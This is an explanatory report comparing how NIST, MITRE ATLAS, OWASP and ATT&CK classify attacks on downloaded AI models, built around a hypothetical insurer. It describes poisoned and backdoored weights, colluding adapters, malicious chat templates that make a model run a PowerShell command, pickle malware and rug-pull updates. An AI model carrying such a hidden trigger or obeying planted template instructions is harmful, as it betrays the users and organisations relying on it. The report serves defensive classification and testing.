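A case study lists the steps of one attack in order, with the technique used in each. According to MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) release notes, the examples on the technique pages come from these steps. MITRE also records who carried out the attack, the target, the date, and whether the case was an incident or an exercise. Of the first ten case studies, four are incidents and six are exercises. An incident isn't always a crime. In one of the four, security researchers discovered that the company Clearview AI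 had left its source code exposed.

Describing attacks as sequences helps defenders choose where to intervene. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to ATLAS techniques and looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on. Defending against one of these techniques can stop attacks that otherwise have little in common.

### From publication to malicious update

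To get the insurer to download a harmful model, an attacker first has to put it where the insurer will find it. ATLAS classifies this as Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts (AML.T0115), which has sub-techniques for datasets, models and agent tools. The model can be new or an altered copy of a legitimate one.

The technique describes an attacker's act, so it doesn't apply when an honest publisher trains a model on poisoned web pages. The attacker's step in that case is Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020), although the insurer gets the model in the same way.

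The next step is AI Supply Chain Compromise (AML.T0010), in which the attacker gets into a system through something its owner obtained from outside. It has six sub-techniques:

- Hardware (.000), such as the graphics chips that run models.
- AI Software (.001), which includes libraries, inference engines and the packages they depend on.
- Data (.002), including labels that an outside contractor has added.
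- Model (.003), the usual code for a downloaded model.
- Container Registry (.004), where an attacker overwrites an image in the victim's own store of container images. The image may include an altered model.
- AI Agent Tool (.005), an add-on that lets an agent use other software or data.

The model sub-technique covers both conventional malware and attacks on what the model has learned. A malicious pickle file and a backdoored set of weights therefore have the same ATLAS identifier, whereas NIST's taxonomy leaves out most malicious code. ATLAS covers look-alike names less well, mentioning them under software but not under models, while the national agencies' joint guidance mentions them for models too.

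A harmful file has no effect until the victim loads or runs it, and Unsafe AI Artifacts (AML.T0011.000) covers this step. A malicious pickle file runs when the loader opens it, while a poisoned chat template runs each time the model prepares to reply. According to the technique's description, the attacker does not need to exploit a software flaw, because a file can do harm through features the software is meant to support.

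Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018) covers the changes an attacker makes to a model. Attackers usually make these changes before the model is published, but they can also make them later, inside the victim's systems. The sub-technique Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) covers changes to the weights, whether the attacker edited them directly or trained the model on poisoned data. PoisonGPT's false claim about the moon landing and a backdoor with a secret trigger therefore get the same code. A separate sub-technique, AML.T0043.004, covers inserting the trigger into an input.

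Modify AI Model Architecture (.001) covers added or removed operations, such as ShadowLogic's extra branches in the computation graph. Embed Malware (.002) covers code hidden in a model file, and Modify Prompt Construction Logic (.003) covers altered templates and similar parts. The general description of AML.T0018 also includes models that misbehave only under certain "deployment conditions", a phrase broad enough to cover attacks that appear only after quantization.

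The last technique in the sequence is AI Supply Chain Rug Pull (AML.T0109), which MITRE added on March 30, 2026. The attacker publishes a legitimate component, waits for people to adopt it, and then releases a malicious update. The attacker waits because users tend to examine a component most closely when they first choose it. Uploading a malicious version from an honest publisher's stolen account is not a rug pull in this sense, because the attacker did not build the trust that the update exploits.

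### What the maturity labels mean

MITRE's *Updates* (2025) records that ATLAS introduced maturity labels in September 2025. A technique is "Feasible" if it has worked in research, "Demonstrated" if someone has shown it working in an exercise or on a realistic system, and "Realized" if attackers have used it in a real incident. The table gives the labels in release 2026.07.

| Step | Feasible | Demonstrated | Realized |
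|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing (T0115) | – | Datasets | Models, agent tools |
| Supply chain compromise (T0010) | Hardware | Container registry | Software, data, model, agent tool |
| Running an unsafe artifact (T0011.000) | – | – | Unsafe AI artifacts |
| Manipulating the model (T0018) | – | Poisoned weights, changed architecture, changed prompt construction | Embedded malware |
| Malicious update (T0109) | – | – | Rug pull |

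A technique can have a higher label than some of its sub-techniques. AML.T0018 is labeled Realized, but only one of its four sub-techniques, embedded malware, has that label. If the insurer's analyst coded a backdoor in the weights as AML.T0018 instead of the more specific AML.T0018.000, which is only Demonstrated, a manager could conclude that criminals already use such backdoors.

The labels can also conflict. Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) is labeled Realized, but AML.T0018.000, which includes models trained on poisoned data, has a lower label. The higher label may rest on incidents quite unlike a backdoored download. One early case study covers Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its Twitter conversations. In 2016, users flooded it with abusive messages until it became abusive too, and Microsoft shut it down within a day.

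ATLAS labels Embed Malware as Realized, but it labels AML.T0112.001, which covers taking over a computer through malware in an AI artifact, as only Feasible. Embedding malware in a model doesn't always give an attacker full control of the computer. But the remote access trojans and command lines found in model files were meant to give that control, so the Feasible label looks out of date.

### Why missing records are weak evidence

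The labels for AML.T0018 suggest that MITRE knows of real attacks that used malware in model files but none that used poisoned weights. The searches of model hubs suggest the same, but a backdoor in the weights is also much harder to discover than malware because its effects look like ordinary mistakes.

Suppose ten attackers each released a model with poisoned weights, and each attack had a 5% chance of being discovered and made public. The chance that none of the ten would become public is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If each attack had a 50% chance of discovery, as might be true of noisy malware, that figure would be about 0.1%, and the absence of reported attacks would be strong evidence that such attacks were rare or nonexistent.

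ATLAS also has few case studies. EC-Council, a security training company, counted 57 in August 2026 in its guide *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026). These cover every kind of attack on AI, and some are exercises. Ali and Case found more than 57 malicious models in a single search of model hubs. MITRE chooses case studies to illustrate techniques, so they can't show how often attacks happen.

Attackers may also have had little reason to poison weights so far. A cryptocurrency miner starts earning money as soon as someone loads the file, but a backdoor is useful only if the attacker can get the trigger to a model that makes decisions worth manipulating. The lower label is therefore a fair reason to check for malware first, but not to trust a model's behavior.

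### A new entry for chat templates

MITRE added Modify Prompt Construction Logic (AML.T0018.003) on July 31, 2026, a year after Pillar Security published its demonstration of a poisoned chat template. Besides chat templates, the entry covers tokenizer settings, the markers that separate speakers, and the format a model uses to call tools. It lists GGUF as a format that can store such changes in the same file as the weights.

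MITRE labeled the new sub-technique Demonstrated, which was reasonable at the time. Less than four months later, two accounts published models with malicious templates on Hugging Face. Those cases appear to meet the definition of Realized because real attackers used the technique, although nobody has confirmed an infected computer.

The label in release 2026.07 predates the November campaigns. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has moved to monthly releases. Anyone who relies on the label should therefore check it in the current release.

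ATLAS's website also lets users filter techniques by maturity, which Cunningham and Dotter say helps them prioritize between emerging and mature threats. The template case shows the risk of using this filter too strictly, because an insurer that defended itself only against Realized techniques would have had no reason to check its templates in November. A demonstration should be enough to justify an easy check, such as comparing a template with the original.

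### How changes break older mappings

Organizations often map their defenses or past incidents to ATLAS codes, and these mappings become outdated as the catalog changes. Older documents use AML.T0058 for publishing a poisoned model, but release 2026.07 no longer has that code and lists the same act as AML.T0115.001. An insurer that searched its records for only the new code would miss every case filed under the old one.

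MITRE can also change what an ATLAS entry means without changing its code. On the day it added the template entry, MITRE revised the descriptions of Unsafe AI Artifacts and Manipulate AI Model, which now both include the parts of a model that build its prompts. An analyst who used either code in 2025 may have meant something narrower. Checking that the code still exists would not reveal the difference.

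Old mappings also become incomplete as ATLAS adds entries. The sub-technique for agent tools, AML.T0010.005, dates from March 2026. Cunningham and Dotter report that a project begun in 2024 helped add or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, over 10 mitigations and over 20 case studies.

Links between catalogs also go out of date. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports that ATT&CK split its Defense Evasion tactic in April 2026. Three months later, ATLAS still had a single Defense Evasion tactic, linked to one ATT&CK code, TA0005. That link won't take readers to both parts of the split.

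The insurer can limit these problems by recording the technique's name and the release number beside each code, as in "AML.T0018.003, Modify Prompt Construction Logic, release 2026.07". A sentence describing what the attacker did stays useful for longer, because an analyst can recode it under any later release.

### Mitigations for a downloaded model

MITRE lists 37 mitigations and links each to the techniques it can counter. Six are linked to the model sub-technique, AML.T0010.003.

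| Mitigation | Use with a downloaded model | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Control Access to AI Models and Data at Rest (M0005) | Restrict who can change models in the company's own storage | No help if the model was already harmful on arrival |
| Predictive AI Ensembles (M0006) | Use several different models, so that a flaw in one does less damage | Suits labels and scores better than free text |
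| Validate AI Model (M0008) | Test whether the model responds to backdoor triggers | Testers rarely know the trigger |
| Code Signing (M0013) | Accept only properly signed model files | A signed model can contain a backdoor |
| AI Model Distribution Methods (M0017) | Keep the model on a server, so that nobody can repackage an app with a malicious copy | Matters mainly for models shipped to users' devices |
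| AI Red Team (M0035) | Send a harmless altered model through the usual approval process to see whether anyone stops it | Tests the process, not a particular model |

The red team entry, new in July 2026, is the most practical addition for a buyer. The insurer could change a few weights in a model it already uses and ask a developer to submit the altered copy for approval. If the copy reached the production server, the insurer would know that its staff weren't comparing hashes.

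The six mitigations omit several checks that work well against malicious downloads. MITRE links checksum verification (M0014) to supply chain compromise in general and to its data sub-technique, but not to its model sub-technique. It lists an AI bill of materials (M0023) only under the general technique. Vulnerability scanning (M0016) appears under Unsafe AI Artifacts, with advice that scanners should be able to handle damaged files. The insurer should therefore read the mitigations for AML.T0010, AML.T0010.003 and AML.T0011.000 together.

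Most of the mitigations for publishing a poisoned model (AML.T0115.001) are steps for the hub to take, such as scanning uploads for malware and testing models for backdoors before listing them. The insurer can't do this for Hugging Face, but it can run the same checks before adding a model to its own internal store.

ATLAS's mitigations cover template changes the least. ATLAS links code signing and access control to changes in a model's weights and architecture, but not to template changes (AML.T0018.003), probably because that entry is so new. Both would still help, since a signature that covers the whole GGUF file also covers its template, and access control can stop someone from altering the template after approval. None of the 37 mitigations specifically includes comparing a template with the original publisher's, although that is the simplest way to find an added instruction.

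## The same attacks classified under each framework

Suppose the insurer's security team has to record six attacks on third-party models. The table gives the closest codes in NIST AI 100-2, ATLAS release 2026.07 and OWASP's 2026 list. The last column uses ATT&CK and CWE, MITRE's catalog of software weaknesses, to classify the conventional parts of each attack.

A dagger marks a code already published for the case. ThreatRoundup gives the ATT&CK codes for the credential stealer, and its *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) gives those for the template campaign. OWASP's 2025 edition used PoisonGPT as an example in its supply chain entry, which is now LLM04. The unmarked codes are interpretations of the published definitions, and another analyst could reasonably choose differently.

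| Case | NIST | ATLAS | OWASP 2026 | ATT&CK or CWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Llama model that steals credentials, found by JFrog | None | AML.T0018.002 | LLM04 | T1195.001†, T1059.006†, T1552.001†, T1613†, T1567.001†; CWE-502 |
| PoisonGPT, edited to give one false answer | NISTAML.051, .024 | AML.T0018.000 | LLM04†, LLM05 | None |
| Backdoor that survives fine-tuning | NISTAML.051, .023 | AML.T0018.000, AML.T0043.004 | LLM05 | None |
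| Adapters that are harmful only together | NISTAML.051, .04 | AML.T0018.000 | LLM05 | None |
| Poisoned chat template with an appended trojan | No exact code; NISTAML.018 is closest for the template | AML.T0018.003, AML.T0018.002 | LLM04, LLM05 | T1027.009†, T1059.001†, T1053.005†, T1555.003†, T1090.003†, T1496.001† |
| Namespace reuse | None for the takeover; NISTAML.051 if the new model is poisoned | AML.T0021 | LLM04 | CWE-494 |

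The table omits three ATLAS codes that all six cases share: AML.T0115.001 for publishing the model, AML.T0010.003 for reaching the victim through it, and AML.T0011.000 for the victim loading or running it.

ATLAS classifies PoisonGPT, the lasting backdoor and the colluding adapters under the same model manipulation code, because the attacker changed weights in each. The insurer can't tell from the code how to find the problem. Asking about the moon landing exposes PoisonGPT, but a tester needs the trigger to expose the backdoor and the right combination of adapters to expose the collusion.

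No framework has a code for a backdoor's ability to survive fine-tuning. The closest match is ATLAS's Persistence tactic, which MITRE defines as keeping a foothold through events such as restarts and changed passwords. The tactic's description includes manipulated models but doesn't distinguish backdoors that survive fine-tuning from those it would remove, so the analyst has to explain the difference in words.

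The colluding adapters fit NIST's index poorly for another reason. They are designed to make a model comply with harmful requests, which NIST calls misuse, but the only attack NIST lists under misuse is prompt injection. The analyst can therefore record only the class, NISTAML.04.

*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* lists "Compositional Fine-tuning Alignment Subversion" among four narrow risks that OWASP's working group folded into broader entries (Lambros and Wilson, 2026). Invicti reports that LLM05:2026 absorbed fine-tuning subversion, so the adapters fit best there.

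### Why the credential stealer has no NIST code

An analyst can apply the limit that Vassilev and colleagues set on their taxonomy by asking whether an attack would still work if the model had learned nothing. The credential stealer would still work, because its repository held a malicious program instead of a working model.

Classifying the stealer under "Compromising connected resources" (NISTAML.039), part of the index's privacy class, would wrongly suggest that someone had manipulated a working model into leaking data. The stealer did take secrets from a connected system, but they came from the computer's settings and files, and no model revealed them.

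In a report to one of the national agencies, the insurer could use the joint guidance's label, "part of NISTAML.05", and add "malicious code".

ATT&CK describes the theft in much more detail. ThreatRoundup lists codes for running Python (T1059.006), collecting stored credentials (T1552.001), examining the container the program is running in (T1613) and uploading the results to a code repository (T1567.001). T1195.001 fits less well because it covers tampering with software dependencies and development tools, whereas this attacker published a new fake model instead of altering something people already used.

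CWE-502 describes a program that loads saved objects from an untrusted source. It applies to the stealer's two pickle files but not to its Python files.

The insurer therefore needs two MITRE catalogs to describe the whole attack. *Enterprise LLM Threat Atlas* (2026), by the security firm Intrinsec, uses ATLAS for AI-specific techniques and ATT&CK for the rest of an intrusion.

### How the template campaign strains "model poisoning"

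By contrast, the template in Mir2k's models would not work if the weights were random, because the model would produce nonsense instead of the PowerShell line that extracts the trojan. The attack depends on the model having learned to follow instructions, so the template falls within the scope of NIST's taxonomy. The trojan itself is outside that scope because PowerShell can extract it from the file whatever the weights are.

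Model poisoning is the obvious NIST category for the template attack, although the attacker didn't need to change any weights. The joint guidance defines model poisoning broadly enough to cover the attack if "model" means everything in the GGUF file, but not if it means only the weights.

Prompt injection (NISTAML.018) better describes how the attack works, since the attacker's text changes what the model does. But this text came with the model, while prompt injection normally comes in a user's message or a document.

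The choice of label affects the response, because each could lead a team to a defense that would fail. A team that treated the case as model poisoning might compare the weights with the original publisher's and find no difference. A team that treated it as prompt injection might mark outside text as untrusted, which did little against poisoned templates in Fogel and colleagues' tests.

ATLAS's code AML.T0018.003 is the most useful label for whoever has to respond, because it points to the template.

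Another ATLAS code, AI Supply Chain Rug Pull (AML.T0109), doesn't strictly apply because the files contained the trojan from the start. The attack still resembles a rug pull in that Mir2k replaced clean templates with malicious ones.

The trojan needs its own codes, and ThreatRoundup lists six. Three cover the trojan's concealment in the model file (T1027.009), the PowerShell command (T1059.001), and the scheduled task that keeps the trojan running (T1053.005). The other three cover password theft from browsers, hidden communication through several relays, and cryptocurrency mining. None covers the altered template, so a record with only these codes would leave out why the victim ran the command.

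### What each framework sorts by

NIST classifies attacks by the property damaged and the stage of learning, ATLAS by the attacker's step, and OWASP by the risk to an application, so they can classify the same events differently, as they do with namespace reuse.

Suppose a stranger registers the deleted HarborAI account and uploads a new model called claims-sorter. An analyst using ATLAS can already record establishing an account (AML.T0021) and publishing the model. OWASP's supply chain entry applies once the insurer's code downloads the replacement, because the insurer has received a different model from the one it requested.

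Under NIST's taxonomy, the analyst has to examine the files before choosing a code. A replacement with a backdoor would be an integrity attack delivered through the supply chain. A replacement that only ran a malicious program, like the ones Unit 42 tested, would have no clear code, even though the stranger took over the name in the same way.

CWE describes a flaw in the insurer's own software. The insurer's code downloaded a model by name without checking that it was the right one, which matches CWE-494, downloading code without an integrity check. This label helps the developer who has to fix the problem, because it points to pinning the version. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) similarly matches each risk in OWASP's 2025 list to CWE categories.

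### Choosing a framework for a task

NIST's taxonomy is most useful for threat modeling, which means working out what could go wrong before building a system. The insurer's team could consider what each of the attacker's goals would mean for the claims model. An integrity attack might make the model approve false claims, and a privacy attack might reveal old letters used in fine-tuning. The team would then ask what access the attacker would need for each goal, and at what stage.

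This leads the team to consider poisoned training data even if no real case is known. The team would have to add malicious files and stolen accounts separately.

ATLAS is better for incident reporting because its codes describe a sequence. A report on Mir2k's models could list the upload, the download, the changed template and the hidden program as separate steps. Another company could then look for signs of each step on its own systems. If the report also included ATT&CK codes, the company would know what to look for after the trojan started.

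OWASP's list is better suited to setting priorities than to describing attacks. Its ten ranked risks are few enough to discuss at a budget meeting. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) calls the list clear and practical but notes that it isn't meant to categorize attackers' techniques in detail.

The insurer would also have to adjust the ranking to its own systems. Excessive Agency ranks third and Data and Model Poisoning fifth, but poisoning deserves more attention for a letter sorter without tools, which has little agency to abuse. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) suggests turning each entry into a set of tests, with example prompts, ways to vary them and a rule for what counts as a failure.

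CoSAI's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems* (2025) uses NIST for governance, ATLAS for attack techniques and OWASP for practical advice. The NIST document it discusses in detail is the AI Risk Management Framework, not the taxonomy of attacks. A contract that asks a supplier to "map threats to NIST" should therefore name the NIST document.

### How much the frameworks cover

Several research groups have looked for gaps in the existing frameworks, often while proposing one of their own. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) reports that its taxonomy covers more than ATLAS, OWASP's LLM list and the threat reports of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It covers more partly because it includes fairness and reliability, which a catalog of attacks would not be expected to cover. The broader coverage doesn't show that the new taxonomy describes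 attacks on models any better.

*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) searched the AI Incident Database, research papers and machine learning code repositories for threats missing from ATLAS. The first eight database incidents it lists include six labeled "traditional" and two labeled adversarial. This makes the gap in ATLAS look smaller, because its users can often find a conventional technique in ATT&CK.

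The frameworks have wider gaps in their coverage of newer technology. *MCP-38* (2026) examines threats to the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools and data. It rates coverage of these threats as partial in OWASP's 2025 LLM list, indirect in ATT&CK and absent in NIST's risk management framework.

Lambros and Wilson provide a rough measure of how much OWASP's list covers. They compared 6,639 incidents with 20 candidate risks, including the ten already on the list, and 2,394 (36%) fitted none of them. They don't consider this a failure of the list, because these incidents included facial recognition errors and biased hiring tools, which are not security flaws in language models.

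### Whether analysts choose the same codes

A code is useful for comparing incidents only if different analysts would choose it for the same attack. Researchers often measure such agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two analysts agree on 90% of their decisions and would have agreed on 60% by chance, κ is 0.3 / 0.4, or 0.75. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

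The closest evidence on agreement between human analysts comes from ATT&CK. For *CTI2TTP* (2026), people read threat reports sentence by sentence and decided whether each technique was present. Their agreement scores were 0.76 on one collection and 0.74 on the disputed cases in another, levels that researchers usually consider substantial.

The readers disagreed mostly about sentences that described two actions or implied a technique without naming it. Reports on model attacks have the same problem. For example, "The model told users to run a command" could refer to a poisoned template, a backdoor in the weights or an injected prompt. Agreement on ATLAS codes is probably lower, because these readers followed a shared protocol and worked with an older, better-known catalog.

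Lambros and Wilson tested how well three language models, rather than people, sorted the incidents into OWASP's categories. Human checks showed how often each label was right. The Supply Chain label was right 93% of the time. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, which concerns the stored lists of numbers that a model searches to find relevant documents, was right only 13% of the time, partly because the models confused it with Data and Model Poisoning.

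The models did worse on another OWASP team's collection of 46 incidents involving AI agents, reproducing only 26% of that team's labels. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to use a language model to assign codes without review.

### Overlap and late additions

Critics complain that the categories overlap. *MCP-38* gives the example of a tool that changes its behavior after a user has approved it. This attack fits several entries in OWASP's list for agents but matches none exactly, so the list is less useful to the engineer who has to fix the problem.

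Lambros and Wilson, who help lead OWASP's LLM project, accept that some categories overlap. Their example is a deepfake video that spreads political disinformation, which fits three of the candidate risks. They attribute this to ambiguity in the categories, not a labeling mistake. The insurer can record every code that fits a single incident, but when it compiles statistics, an incident in two categories is either counted twice or someone has to choose between them.

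Vassilev and colleagues defend their terminology more generally, as a starting point for a common language that isn't intended to be exhaustive.

Frameworks also add new attacks late, as MITRE did with chat templates. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), which presents a competing framework, criticizes MITRE ATLAS for covering fast-changing threats incompletely and for relying on documented attacks instead of anticipating new ones. The second criticism is only partly fair, because ATLAS also includes techniques that have worked only in research.

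MITRE has responded with a project that expanded ATLAS's content and sped up its reporting on new incidents (Cunningham, 2026). MITRE also plans plugins for Caldera, its software for rehearsing attacks, so that defenders can practice against the techniques in ATLAS.

OWASP can include new threats before there are many incidents, because its ranking depends mainly on expert votes. But a high expert ranking doesn't guarantee an entry. Experts ranked persistent memory poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts what an agent remembers between sessions, fourth among the 20 candidates, while it ranked sixteenth in the incident data. OWASP's working group is tracking it but did not give it a separate entry in the 2026 list.

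### Missing frequencies

None of these frameworks gives the insurer the likelihood of an attack, and NIST's taxonomy and ATLAS aren't designed to. Vassilev and colleagues also decline to recommend how much risk an organization should accept, because that depends on how the organization uses AI.

Adding frequencies would be hard, as OWASP's use of incident data shows. Lambros and Wilson compared the experts' ranking with one based on incidents and found a kappa of 0.20. The plausible range, −0.16 to 0.57, includes zero, so the agreement may be no better than chance.

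The data were also insufficient to estimate Data and Model Poisoning. OWASP therefore ranked that risk by the expert vote alone, and only about 29 people responded to the survey. Excessive Agency, Supply Chain, and Data and Model Poisoning rank third, fourth and fifth, but their plausible ranges overlap and Lambros and Wilson treat them as tied. The insurer has no reason to spend more on one of them just because it ranks higher.

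Lambros and Wilson reply that the incident data is useful but too noisy to justify overruling the experts, so it counts for only a quarter of the ranking. They also had four language models re-sort a test set of incidents and found no reliable improvement on the original incident-based ranking. This suggests that the choice of model matters little, but it doesn't show that the experts are right, because all the models worked from the same incomplete public records.

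### Mapping mistaken for protection

An organization can match every listed risk to a control and still be exposed. For example, the insurer might enter "code signing" beside AML.T0010.003 and mark the risk as covered, even though a backdoored model can have a valid signature.

*From Models to Services* (2026) found a similar gap in research on companies that sell access to models. OWASP, ATLAS and the Cloud Security Alliance all list resource abuse, such as running up a customer's bill, but none of the defenses the study examined addresses it. The study's mapping uses LLM04 for Data and Model Poisoning, which became LLM05 in August 2026, so it was out of date when the study appeared that November.

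CoSAI says that ATLAS lacks the defensive playbooks that make ATT&CK practical, and Cisco's report says that ATLAS doesn't prescribe controls. ATLAS does list mitigations, but many are general, and organizations still have to decide how to apply them.

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks. OWASP reasonably presents it as a way to find gaps and plan a security program. Each link identifies a relevant control, but an organization still has to test whether its own version of that control works.

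The insurer could therefore record a test result beside each code. For AML.T0018.003, the entry might give the date staff last compared the model's template with the publisher's, the hash of the file they checked, and any differences they found. For a backdoor in the weights, the entry should also name the triggers and behaviors staff tested, so a later reader doesn't mistake a limited test for proof that the model has no backdoor.
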